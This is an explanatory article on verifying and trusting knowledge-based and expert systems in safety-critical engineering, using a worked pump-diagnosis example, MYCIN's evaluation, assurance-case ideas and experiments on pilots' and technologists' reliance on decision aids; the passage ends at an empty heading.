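# Trust and verification of knowledge-based systems in safety-critical engineering

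## Knowledge-based systems and safety-critical engineering

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge, such as rules, facts, models or probabilities. A system whose knowledge comes from human specialists is usually called an expert system. British writers of the 1980s also used the term "intelligent knowledge-based system", or IKBS. Typical tasks are diagnosing faults, planning operations and advising people who lack a specialist's training or time. Safety-critical engineering is the design of equipment whose failure can kill or injure people, such as flight controls, railway signalling, chemical plants and medical devices.

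Engineers began using knowledge-based systems in safety-critical work in the 1980s, when the space and aviation fields needed programs that could monitor a spacecraft or help a pilot in trouble. In *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Johnson warned that many of the systems then proposed for the space station would cause deaths if they failed in operation, and that no credible method of validating them existed.

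### Three rules for a pump

A knowledge-based system has two main parts, a knowledge base that holds what the builders have written down about the subject and an inference engine that applies it to the case at hand. This design became familiar through MYCIN, a program that a Stanford group began in the early 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by members of the group, claims that no earlier AI program had kept so much specialised knowledge so clearly separate from the procedures that use it. MYCIN's knowledge base was a set of if-then rules, called a rule base, that grew from 200 rules to about 500.

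An invented case with only three rules is enough to show the mechanism. A chemical plant depends on one pump to cool its reactor, and an engineer has written down the following:

1. If the discharge pressure is low and the motor current is low, then gas is collecting in the pump (0.7).
2. If the pump crackles, then gas is collecting in the pump (0.5).
3. If gas is collecting in the pump, then the reactor is about to lose its cooling (0.9).

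The number after each rule is a certainty factor, MYCIN's measure of how strongly the "if" part supports the "then" part. In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, van Melle explains that the scale runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and facts about the case have certainty factors too. Suppose the pressure gauge definitely reads low (1.0), the current meter flickers around its low mark (0.8), and an operator thinks she hears crackling (0.6).

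In forward chaining, the inference engine starts with these facts and runs every rule whose "if" part they satisfy. Rule 1 has two conditions joined by "and", so the engine takes the lower of their certainties, 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's own 0.7 to get 0.56 for gas in the pump. Rule 2 gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the same conclusion. Two pieces of support should count for more than one but never add up to more than 1, so the engine applies the second only to the doubt left by the first: 0.56 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.692. Gas in the pump is now a fact that satisfies rule 3, and multiplying 0.692 by that rule's 0.9 gives about 0.62 for the loss of cooling. Lacher works a similar example the same way in *Stanford Certainty factor Algebra*, a page of university course notes.

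Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and works back to the data. Suppose someone wants to know whether the reactor is about to lose its cooling. The engine searches for rules that conclude anything about cooling and finds rule 3, which depends on whether there is gas in the pump. It then uses rules 1 and 2 to address that question. The engine reads pressure and current from the instruments, but no instrument measures crackling, so it displays a question on the operator's screen. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, which made its questions easy to explain. A physician who typed WHY saw the rule that had led to the question.

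Both directions give 0.62 here, but only if the engine waits to run rule 3 until rules 1 and 2 have both run. An engine that ran rule 3 straight after rule 1 would get 0.50 and might never run rule 3 again. Johnson lists this dependence on rule order among the common instabilities of such systems. The result can also depend on wording, even between versions that most engineers would regard as the same statement. Suppose crackling and vibration each have a certainty of 0.6 and each supports the gas diagnosis at 0.5. If the engineer writes one rule with an "or" in it, the engine takes the higher certainty and gets 0.30, but if she writes two rules, it combines their results and gets 0.51.

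Certainty factors are not probabilities, although they look like them. The Stanford group's retrospective, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, concedes that most of MYCIN's factors mixed the likelihood of a conclusion with how serious it would be to overlook it, so a dangerous organism got a higher number than its frequency would justify. The same chapter describes a fault in the early arithmetic, which subtracted the evidence against a hypothesis from the evidence for it and ignored any hypothesis whose certainty did not exceed 0.2. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a hypothesis to 0.999, but one contrary rule at 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199, and MYCIN would drop it. In the pump example, one bad sensor could cancel an alarm that every other reading supported. The group changed the formula in about 1977, and the same evidence then gave 0.99. Even so, *Probabilistic Interpretations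 for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of a certainty factor contradicted the functions MYCIN used to combine them.

This apparently did not hurt MYCIN much in practice. In 1979 two members of the project, Clancey and Cooper, reran ten meningitis cases while rounding the certainty factors in the rules ever more coarsely. When they left only three values (0, 0.5 and 1 on the usual scale), the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended therapy changed in only three. The retrospective's explanation is that one drug often covers many organisms. This tolerance depends on the domain and would not extend to a plant in which two faults require opposite actions.

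### What the store holds and what it leaves out

Knowledge-based systems store their knowledge explicitly, whereas ordinary programs embed it in procedures. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, illustrates the difference with temperature conversion. A knowledge-based converter stores the equation C = (F − 32) × 5/9, and a general solver uses it to convert in either direction. A conventional program has a separate procedure for each direction and contains no explicit statement of the relation between the two scales.

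Yet a rule base makes only some of the knowledge explicit. Rule 1 links low pressure and low current to gas but leaves out the reason, which is that an impeller does less work on gas than on liquid and so builds up less pressure. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* objected that MYCIN's links between data and hypotheses rest on models of disease that the rule base does not contain, and that anyone who wants to justify a rule or change it safely needs those models. Rushby calls rules of thumb surface knowledge and the principles beneath them deep knowledge. Deep knowledge is often scarce in medicine. It is more available for machines, because their designers presumably know how they work, but the program must still choose the model that fits the circumstances.

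Rules are now one of several forms of knowledge these systems use. Another is the ontology, a formal vocabulary for a domain that contains classes, relations and statements about them, such as "every centrifugal pump is a pump" and "every centrifugal pump has an impeller". If a unit is recorded as a centrifugal pump, a reasoning program can infer that it has an impeller. The definitions and logic are explicit, but developers usually do not state what purpose they designed the classes for, or whether a missing statement means "no" or only that nobody has recorded the answer.

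A Bayesian network stores variables, arrows from each variable to those it directly influences, and a table of probabilities for each variable given its immediate causes. It is more similar to a rule base than it looks. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, pointed out that a conditional probability in a diagnosis program can always be read as a rule: if the evidence holds, conclude the hypothesis with probability X. The network adds a sound calculus for combining these probabilities, so if the calculation is exact, the order in which evidence arrives doesn't affect the answer. People still have to judge which variables to include, which arrows to leave out and where to get the probabilities, and the file may not record those judgements.

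The newest form is a language model that answers from retrieved documents. A search component finds relevant passages, for example in the pump's maintenance manuals, and the model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, uses them to compose an answer. The documents are the explicit store, a knowledge base in the traditional sense, and people can read them, correct them and trace an answer back to them. But the model replaces the traditional inference engine, and it produces answers from the passages using learned numerical weights instead of written rules. It may also add information from its training that the manuals do not contain.

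### Hazards, and what a program can do about them

In safety engineering, a hazard is a state or source from which harm can come, such as the reactor without cooling in the example. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. A safety function is an action that brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, such as closing the reactor's feed valve when cooling fails. Industrial standards grade these functions by how rarely they may fail. Uber (1988), in *Software System Safety*, observes that a program can create hazards through the hardware it connects to, though it is not hazardous in itself.

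Much therefore depends on whether the system responds to the 0.62 by displaying a message or by closing the valve. Rushby calls the first kind of system a decision aid and the second autonomous, but he reports folklore that people seldom use decision aids as aids. They either ignore the advice or follow it every time, in which case the person only carries out the system's decision. Johnson argues similarly that in many emergencies a pilot must act on the program's conclusion at once, with no time to ask how the program reached it, and that a pilot who had the time would hardly have needed the program. So having a human in the loop does not by itself lower the standard of evidence required.

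Verification and validation provide different kinds of evidence. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that both the system and its specification suit the real task and the real world. For example, a reviewer verifies a program by confirming that it combines rules 1 and 2 by the stated formula, and validates it by running gas through a pump to see whether the motor current really drops. Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation of KBS*, found that authors used the two words interchangeably and redefined them from paper to paper.

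### The missing specification

Verifying a system requires something to check it against. In conventional "waterfall" software development, engineers write the requirements, derive a design from them, then write and test the code, checking the result of each phase against the one before. Johnson reports that review teams for spacecraft and aircraft based their reliability estimates on the absence of serious errors in testing and on evidence that the developers had followed good engineering practice and could trace the program back to its specifications.

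Expert systems tend to lack that documentation because people often build them when nobody can write the specification. An experienced operator can tell that a pump is about to fail but cannot fully explain how, and Rushby cites psychological evidence that people often cannot report accurately on their own mental processes.

Johnson attributes the difficulty to two differences from conventional software, one of structure and one of functionality. The structural difference is the split between knowledge base and reasoning algorithm, which she thinks might even help validation. The practical obstacle, when she wrote, was that the usual tools did not carry over. The favoured languages, LISP and Prolog, lacked the strict data types that automatic code checks rely on. Line-by-line code review also worked less well, because reviewers see each piece of knowledge alone and find the interactions hard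 to picture.

The difference in functionality is more fundamental. People expect an expert system to do more than an ordinary program, and much of how it should behave is unknown when the project starts. There may be no established algorithm or agreed level of performance. The knowledge may come from conflicting sources, and the experts may have little time. Even assembling a set of test cases is slow and expensive when there is no agreement on the right answers.

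Developers responded with rapid prototyping, in which they wrote a few rules, ran them, showed the result to the expert, revised, and repeated. MYCIN was developed this way. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the project had early success partly because Shortliffe could quickly show the two medical experts what followed from the rules they had stated at each meeting. The group chose LISP because it cared more about saving days of development than seconds of running time. Rapid prototyping works well for finding out what experts know, but it is a poor way to produce evidence. Lydiard complains that incremental development too often yields undocumented code that nobody can validate because it has no specification. Rushby complains that the tinkering has no stated objective, so there is no way to tell when it is finished. Johnson notes the general advice to throw the prototype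 away or to treat it as a working specification for the real system.

The gap remains once the system is in service. Rushby points out that if no document states the correct behaviour, failures can go unnoticed, because almost any diagnosis may look reasonable until someone strips down the engine or performs the autopsy. He proposed separating the requirements that engineers can state exactly from those that concern competence at the expert task.

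Lydiard concludes that many of the difficulties come from the systems' complexity and how they are developed, not from the technology itself, and would affect any advanced software built the same way. French, Culbert and Hamilton, in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, attribute reliability to disciplined programming and testing, as with any program, but insist that some essential differences remain. Lydiard has a strong case on structure. Johnson herself mentions a research aircraft's control panel whose logic Langley's engineers developed as rules and then coded in C, a conventional language, for a flight test planned for the summer of 1988. Once the rules are in C, engineers can check them with ordinary compilers and code review. But the translation does not help them check functionality, because it does not supply a missing specification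 of what the rules should conclude.

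## What it means to trust such a system

Engineers who ask whether they can rely on a knowledge-based system tend to confuse trust, trustworthiness and assurance. Trust is a person's willingness to act on the system's output. A system is trustworthy if it performs well enough, and fails rarely enough, for its job. Assurance is the grounds for believing that the system is trustworthy, such as test results, proofs and reviews of the rules.

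The pump example shows how trust can exist without the other two. Suppose the operators act on every gas warning because the first dozen were right. Rule 1 takes low discharge pressure and low motor current as signs of gas, but both readings also drop when the coupling between motor and pump shears, because the motor no longer drives the pump. The program still diagnoses gas, and an operator who trusts it will start venting a pump that is no longer turning while the reactor heats up.

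A system can also deserve trust and not get it. If an engineer with thirty years at the plant wrote a flawless rule base, kept no records and retired, the program would be trustworthy. But nobody else would have any reason to think so, and a safety assessor would be right to reject it. Johnson encountered a broader distrust at NASA in the late 1980s. She wrote that the largest obstacle to using knowledge-based systems in critical work was "a categoric lack of confidence in all KBSs" among decision-makers. She attributed this distrust, which did not distinguish good systems from bad ones, to a general wariness of anything radically new.

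A system can be assured without being trustworthy, although people expect good evidence to settle the matter. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats confidence in a safety claim as a probability. If the evidence for each of twenty systems justifies exactly 95% confidence, on average one of them will fall short of its claim, even if nobody has reasoned badly. Assurance also does not automatically produce trust. An operator who remembers an earlier program's false alarms may ignore its replacement, however much evidence supports it.

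### Who has to trust it

An operator decides whether to act on one warning, perhaps within a minute. A safety assessor decides beforehand whether the evidence supports putting the whole system into service, and may take weeks to decide. A regulator decides whether to permit its use at all, on behalf of people who will bear the risk and may never hear of the system.

Regulators seldom judge a program by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers. It considers software as part of a specific function in a specific airplane, because the hazards lie in the surroundings the software acts on. By the same logic, nobody could certify the pump program on its own. It might be acceptable in a plant where a separate device shuts the reactor down at high temperature, but not where its warning is the only protection.

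According to Johnson, developers of systems for experimental aircraft at NASA had to convince a safety team before flight tests could begin, and a run of serious errors during testing alarmed such teams. She therefore wanted developers to find errors early, so that their software was already reliable when it reached the highly visible testing phase. This is sound engineering, but it has a weakness as a way of winning trust. Either good software or weak tests can produce a clean test run, so the assessor has to determine which one did.

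Operators have neither the time nor the training to repeat the assessor's work. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the people who deploy a system should also learn from its assurance why they can trust it, on what assumptions and within what limits. The full argument is often very long, so they expect evaluators to condense it into a "sentencing statement". For the pump program, the statement might include a warning that the gas diagnosis assumes an intact coupling and that operators should check that the shaft is turning before they vent anything. Operators would learn this in training, before any alarm occurs.

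### Bloomfield and Rushby's four questions

Bloomfield and Rushby have worked on critical systems for decades, and Rushby wrote the 1988 NASA report described earlier. In their 2024 paper, they ask what AI developers could learn from fields such as aircraft flight control. They organise the paper around four questions: what the system consists of, how good it must be, how the harm it could do should change the way people develop it, and how much anyone should trust it.

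Bloomfield and Rushby start with the system's boundary because people often draw it too narrowly, around the equipment or the algorithm, and leave out the people and organisations that deliver the service. The pump program's boundary would have to include the gauge, the current meter, the operator who listens for crackling, and whoever sends out revised rules. Sensors are especially important. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, they say the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor that measured the angle of the airflow.

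How good the system has to be depends on how much harm people will tolerate, and engineers cannot settle that alone. The tolerable frequency of plane crashes, for example, is a social and political matter that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. People seem to accept deaths on the road more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains. The paper reports, without giving a source, a judgement that a death caused by an autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than one caused by a human driver. If that is even roughly right, a program that only matches a human expert may not be good enough.

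People need orders of magnitude more confidence in a critical system than in an everyday one. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that developers cannot achieve this by applying everyday methods more carefully. Critical systems need different methods of development and justification. This is a problem for rapid prototyping, because repeatedly revising a prototype does not produce a specification.

How much to trust the system is a separate question from how good it has to be. Bloomfield and Rushby separate the two by asking for two judgements at the end of an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One judgement is how safe the system is, and the other is how confident anyone can be in that assessment. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the pump program misses at most one cooling failure in a hundred, and 50% confident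 that it misses at most one in a million. The second claim describes a much safer program, but it leaves a 50% chance that the true failure rate is worse, and only the first claim limits how much worse it is likely to be.

The two judgements can also change independently. Suppose the plant installs another diagnosis program, written independently by a different team, and compares the results. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that such duplication improves reliability, but they consider it very difficult to say by how much, because the two programs may fail on the same occasions. For example, both teams may have overlooked the coupling. The plant is probably safer, but its owners can claim little more confidence than before.

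Bloomfield and Rushby see complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance itself. Their method, Assurance 2.0, requires reviewers to separate what a test measured from what people want to conclude from it. Suppose the pump program diagnosed all of 200 recorded incidents correctly. To get from this measured claim to the useful claim that it will diagnose the next incident correctly, the developers need a theory of why past incidents resemble future ones. Reviewers must also ask how well the evidence would fit the opposite conclusion. If the engineer wrote the rules from those same 200 incidents, even a program that fails on new ones would probably get a perfect score. A reviewer can attach such a doubt, called a defeater, to any point in the argument, and the developers must then refute it or accept it as a remaining risk.

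The finished argument has to be "indefeasible", meaning that nobody can think of new information that would change the verdict. This standard is strict, but how strict depends on the reviewers' imagination. If none of them thinks of a sheared coupling, the case for the pump program will seem indefeasible even though it is wrong.

An explicit knowledge base helps reviewers somewhat. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assessors of machine-learning components currently have to treat the program as a black box and rely on methods such as random testing and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which give very low confidence. A reviewer of the pump rules can at least read rule 1 and ask what else would lower pressure and current together. If a language model answers from the pump's manuals, the reviewer can question only the manuals in this way.

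### Explanation as a ground for trust

The same readability lets an expert system explain its conclusions, but an explanation does not make a conclusion correct. The common claim that a program is trustworthy because it can explain its conclusions is therefore false if taken literally. When the coupling shears and the operator asks why the program suspects gas, it can display rule 1 and the two low readings. This display records the inference faithfully, but it makes a wrong diagnosis look well founded. The operator would need to know the reason behind the rule and its exceptions, the kind of knowledge that *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* found missing from MYCIN.

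A weaker claim is more plausible, that explanations let a competent person catch some wrong conclusions before acting on them. Johnson's remark about pilots is an argument against depending on this. She makes it in a few sentences, which come apart into these steps:

1. A pilot can use an advisory system only if the pilot is confident of its output.
2. In many emergencies, a pilot has no time to consider how the system reached its conclusion.
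3. A pilot who did have the time would not have needed the system.
4. So wherever the system is needed, the pilot's confidence must come from something other than examining its reasoning on the spot.

It follows that the grounds for confidence have to exist before take-off.

Step 3 is the weak one because it assumes that an adviser can offer only speed. Physicians consulted MYCIN for specialist knowledge and had time to type WHY. A pilot planning a way around a distant storm may have several minutes to spare and still benefit from a program that can search a very large number of routes. Without step 3, the argument covers only emergencies that leave no time to think, which is probably enough for Johnson's purpose. If pilots are going to follow a program's directions in those emergencies, somebody has to show beforehand that the directions are safe.

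One reply to Johnson is that explanations are useful earlier, to developers and assessors, who have the time that pilots lack. A reviewer can run the program on old cases, read its explanations and trace a wrong answer to the rule that produced it. This seems right, but anyone who makes this reply concedes her point about the cockpit. The explanations improve the system and add to the assurance, and the pilot relies on the reviewers having done their job.

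The other reply is that explanations help whenever there is time to consider them, as there often is in medicine. Researchers originally proposed explainable AI, a family of methods for showing why a program gave a particular output, to help clinicians follow the program when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. But according to *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), explainable AI is no longer a primary focus of healthcare AI research. The paper asks whether the idea has untapped potential or addresses a problem that clinicians do not consider pressing. This decline in interest does not prove that explanations fail. But the reply also assumes that people with time to think will catch a program's mistakes, an assumption that experiments have tested.

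### Thirty pilots and a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested what pilots do when a planning aid is sometimes wrong. They were concerned with brittleness, a program's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. The term is still in use, as in an article on "inherently brittle AI" in the June 2026 issue of INCOSE's systems engineering magazine, *INSIGHT*.

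Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, volunteered for a session of about three hours. Each used a computer that showed a map, weather and forecasts, and decided how to reroute a flight around storms. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a route-planning aid. In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes and the computer filled in fuel, arrival times and altitudes. In the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version did all this and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

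All the pilots worked through four cases in the same order. The table shows how many out of ten chose the computer's route or, in Cases 2 and 4, passed the storm on the same side as the computer's route.

| Case | Computer's route | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Clearly better on fuel and time | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
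| 4 | Slightly quicker, but on the side the storm was moving towards | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Case 3 tested for brittleness. The flight went from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, some of which rose well above the aircraft's maximum altitude of 33,000 feet. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so with its default limits of no turbulence and no rain, it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could have merged. A western route was better, but the program would propose it only if the pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and rain. Four pilots with the automatic version took the eastern route, compared with one who had only the sketching tool.

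It would be shallow to say only that those four trusted the computer too much. Layton and colleagues make this criticism of labels such as "overreliant", and their records support it. In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes on both sides of the storm in detail, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group. The group that most often accepted the bad suggestion therefore also explored the most. Several of its pilots rejected the western route solely because moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes for the last third of the flight. They then accepted the computer's route after examining it less closely.

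Case 1 shows how a display can steer attention in this way. Pilots who drew their own routes had to choose one leg at a time, and at one point had to decide whether to stay north of the storm or begin turning south towards the destination. They zoomed in, saw that the southward leg cut close to the forecast storm, and began to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Six of the ten chose a wider path. Most of the pilots with a computed route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine. The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they admit they did not foresee the effect in this case and "unintentionally mimicked" the pilots who had accepted the computer's route.

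The evidence from Case 3 is weaker than the experiment's main lesson might suggest. With ten pilots in each group, a difference between one and four could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.30). The differences in Cases 1 and 2 are statistically stronger, but the computer's routes in those cases were acceptable, so they show that suggestions influence pilots without showing that they do harm. The cases also came in a fixed order, so pilots with the automatic version had already seen two sound suggestions before they reached the poor one. This may have raised their trust, and the design cannot separate that effect from the effect of the display.

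A pilot who distrusts every suggestion from the computer also loses the benefit of the good ones. Pilots who planned without suggestions show what that loss can be. In Case 2, four of the ten pilots without computed routes went south around the storm, into headwinds, and three pilots in that group never looked at the map of winds. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. In Case 3, one pilot sketched a path around the entire storm that used 24% more fuel than the western route. The only pilot in the sketching group who flew between the two severe storms chose each leg on local grounds and never compared whole routes.

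### Letting the program check the person

If a program's early suggestion can distort a person's judgement, it may help to have the person work first and the program comment afterwards. Engineers call this kind of program a critiquing system. DRDC, Canada's defence research agency, defines it as software that takes a problem and the user's partial or finished solution and returns a critique. It can work with limited knowledge, which suits fields where nobody can write down everything that matters.

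*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1996) compared the two roles in a pilot study with 32 certified medical technologists. The task was to identify antibodies in a patient's blood, which laboratories do before a transfusion because the wrong blood can provoke a dangerous reaction. One version of the expert system completed parts of the analysis on request, and the other criticised the technologists' analysis as they worked. The first version led to 29% more errors than the second.

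This fits the flight-planning results, in which pilots who did more of the work themselves were more likely to notice what was doubtful about the situation. But the figure compares two kinds of help and does not by itself show how either compares with working alone. The study was also small and preliminary. It does suggest that two programs with similar knowledge can lead people into different numbers of errors. If so, an assessor who examines only the knowledge base, and not the decision to give the program an advisory role, will miss part of the risk.

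Later research has continued to examine how people reach decisions with an aid, as well as whether the decisions are right. Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025), in *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, ran an experiment in a full-scale anaesthesiology simulator and used conversation analysis to study the diagnostic process. *Over-Relying on Reliance* criticises research on decision support for focusing mainly on measuring trust, reliance, acceptance and performance. The flight-planning study shows what such measures can miss. One pilot with the automatic version sketched his own western route in Case 3, rejected it because of the turbulence and took the computer's eastern one. A tally of accepted suggestions would record him as relying on the machine, although he told the researchers afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

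## How well the system must perform

Suppose the owners of the pump program want it to predict cooling failures as well as an experienced operator. No one can test whether it does until someone specifies which operator they mean, how many mistakes she may make, and whether some mistakes matter more than others. In 1988, Rushby proposed separating exact requirements from expert competence to deal with demands like this one.

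### Service and competency

The conventional requirements, called service requirements, cover input and output formats, processing rate, the explanations the system must offer, and anything else engineers can specify as strictly as for an ordinary program. Developers often load their own rules into a "shell", a ready-made inference engine. Rushby says that they should then hope for equally precise specifications from the shell's supplier.

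Competency requirements concern the expert part of the task. Rushby accepts that these may have to be vague, and gives the example of requiring fault diagnosis "at the level of competence of factory experts". He further divides them into desired competency, which is how well people expect the system to perform, and minimum competency, which is how badly they will allow it to perform. The minimum specifies what the system must always or never do to be safe. Rushby thinks critical users' acceptance of AI software may depend on whether developers can state this minimum precisely and show that the system meets it. Johnson used the same division at NASA and wanted developers to grade each requirement by the consequences of breaking it, from loss of life down to passenger discomfort.

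### Checking an air-load plan

Rushby's main example is the Automated Air Load Planning System (AALPS), which his employer, SRI International, developed to plan how to load an army division's tanks, helicopters and other equipment onto transport aircraft. Desired competency is hard to specify here because it is hard to define an optimal plan, and harder still to tell whether a given plan is optimal. Minimum competency is much clearer. The aircraft's centre of gravity must remain within certain limits (that is, the aircraft must stay in trim) at every stage of unloading, which the crew sometimes does in flight, by parachute. A separate program can check this for any plan that AALPS produces.

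The checker needs little information, as an invented example shows. An aircraft weighs 60 tonnes without cargo, and its centre of gravity must stay within 1 metre of a balance point. It carries two 10-tonne vehicles, one 6 metres ahead of the balance point and one 6 metres behind it, and the crew will drop them from a ramp 10 metres behind the balance point. To find the centre of gravity, the checker multiplies each vehicle's weight by its distance from the balance point, counting distances behind it as negative, then adds the results and divides by the total weight.

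| Stage | Calculation | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Both vehicles in place | (60 − 60) / 80 | 0 m |
| Rear vehicle on the ramp | (60 − 100) / 80 | 0.50 m behind |
| Rear vehicle gone | 60 / 70 | 0.86 m ahead |
| Front vehicle on the ramp | −100 / 70 | 1.43 m behind |

The plan is perfectly balanced at take-off and fails only when the last vehicle reaches the ramp. The checker found this using four weights and distances and no knowledge of how to plan a load. Here, as in many optimisation problems, it is much easier to recognise a valid solution than the best one. Checking each plan is also simpler than proving in advance that the planner can never produce a bad one.

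The checker can approve a dangerous plan if somebody recorded the wrong weight for a tank. It also covers only trim, so somebody else has to check that the floor is strong enough for the tank. An empty aircraft passes every time. A system that does nothing can often meet minimum competency requirements, so a system needs desired requirements too.

### When nobody can specify the right answer

A classification system sorts cases into categories, such as whether an approaching aircraft is friendly or hostile. Rushby points out that everything people know about making this distinction goes into the rule base, so there is no independent specification to check the answers against. A second program built from the same knowledge would repeat the first one's mistakes. The pump program has the same problem, because the engineer who could say what counts as a correct diagnosis has already put what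 she knows into the rules.

It may still be possible to rule out some of the worst errors. Rushby suggests a safety rule: if an aircraft has locked its fire-control radar (the radar that aims its weapons) on to you, the system must classify it as hostile, whatever the other evidence. Engineers can also restrict the system's intermediate conclusions. For instance, it should never treat one radar track as both a ship and a plane, even briefly.

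Rushby also reports, only as a claim, that British ships' radar in the Falklands War failed to classify incoming Exocet missiles as hostile because their radar signature belonged to an ally, France. A safety rule that put an object's behaviour above its apparent nationality would address that kind of error.

Such rules cover only part of what the system must do, though. A program can obey the radar rule and still classify a hostile aircraft as friendly if the aircraft keeps its radar off. A program that calls every aircraft hostile also obeys the rule, and might shoot down an airliner. A second rule could protect aircraft that broadcast a civilian code, but someone would have to decide how the program should treat an aircraft that broadcasts the code and locks on its radar. That person would have to judge which error is worse, because the answer can't be derived from the rule base.

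### Choosing a standard of comparison

Defining desired competency requires a standard for a good answer. Rushby describes two possible standards, the objectively correct answer and the answer experts give when they have the same information as the system. He says developers should agree on one before they start building and then keep to it.

Engineers can sometimes get the objective answer easily. If they have an accurate model of an electrical circuit, they can inject a fault into the model and see whether the system finds it. In medicine the objective answer is often unavailable or irrelevant. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter from the MYCIN project, gives a hypothetical case in which the program recommends drugs against four likely bacteria and the laboratory then finds a fifth, so rare that no expert had expected it. It would be odd to call the advice wrong. The patient's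 outcome doesn't show whether the advice was right either, since some patients die after the best available treatment and others recover after a poor one. The group therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if they all turned out to be wrong.

This is a fair way to judge advice given under uncertainty but a weak safety standard, because it cannot expose a mistake all the experts share, such as forgetting that the pump's coupling can shear.

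Past outcomes can mislead too. *Performing and Managing Expert System Validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) gives the example of a bank that withdraws support from a company because an expert predicts it will do badly. If the company then does badly, the prediction may be part of the reason. The pump has the reverse problem, because if operators stop the reactor at every warning, nobody learns which warnings were false.

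O'Keefe and O'Leary also reject two shortcuts. One is to have the expert who supplied the rules sign off on the system, which may be convenient for legal liability but does little to validate it. The other is to test the system with a professional examination. Such exams test broad knowledge at a basic level, whereas most expert systems cover one narrow subject in depth.

For a program that only advises people, Rushby thinks the main question is whether it helps them do their job, so its competence may not be the most important thing to measure. To test whether it helps, O'Keefe and O'Leary suggest giving the same cases to one group of people with the system and another without it. They also mention a test of EDP-XPERT, an auditing program, in which a significant number of junior specialists changed their assessments after seeing the program's. This shows that the program influenced them,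 but to know whether it helped, the researchers would still need a standard for the right assessment.

### How MYCIN compared with physicians

In the MYCIN group's first two evaluations, the program had received an approval rating of about 75%, well below the 90% the group wanted before clinical use. But the evaluators knew they were judging a computer, and some apparently judged it more harshly for that reason. One objected that the program had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. The group also didn't know what score a human specialist would have received.

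Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems by using a blind comparison. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that a program had written any of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator would have prescribed an equivalent treatment or considered it a reasonable alternative.

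MYCIN's prescriptions received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 (65%), and the best human prescriber's received 50 (62.5%). The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, and the student received 30%. Rushby's report says that the experts judged 65% of MYCIN's recommendations "correct", but the evaluators were asked whether the recommendations were acceptable, which is a slightly weaker standard.

This was an impressive result for a program of the 1970s, but a lead of two ratings out of 80 does not show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. The evaluators also often disagreed with each other. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that any two of them agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time on average. They accepted about 54% of all prescriptions, and two people who accepted prescriptions at random at that rate would agree about half the time. So much disagreement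 tends to bring the scores of good and excellent prescribers closer together. The study's ratings were reliable enough to distinguish a student from a specialist, but probably not a good specialist from a slightly better one.

The same chapter reports a later analysis in which the eight evaluators scored one another's proposed treatments. Four of them scored higher than all ten original prescribers, including MYCIN. These four apparently did better than the program, which no human prescriber in the published comparison had done.

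The group concluded that its 90% target might have been unrealistic. Rushby similarly argues that if experts agree with each other only 70% of the time, it makes no sense to require a system to agree with one of them 90% of the time. That seems right as a way of measuring skill, but it does not make the rejected prescriptions harmless. In a safety-critical task, wide disagreement among experts may be a reason to doubt that any person or system can perform the task reliably enough.

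### A simple formula as the floor

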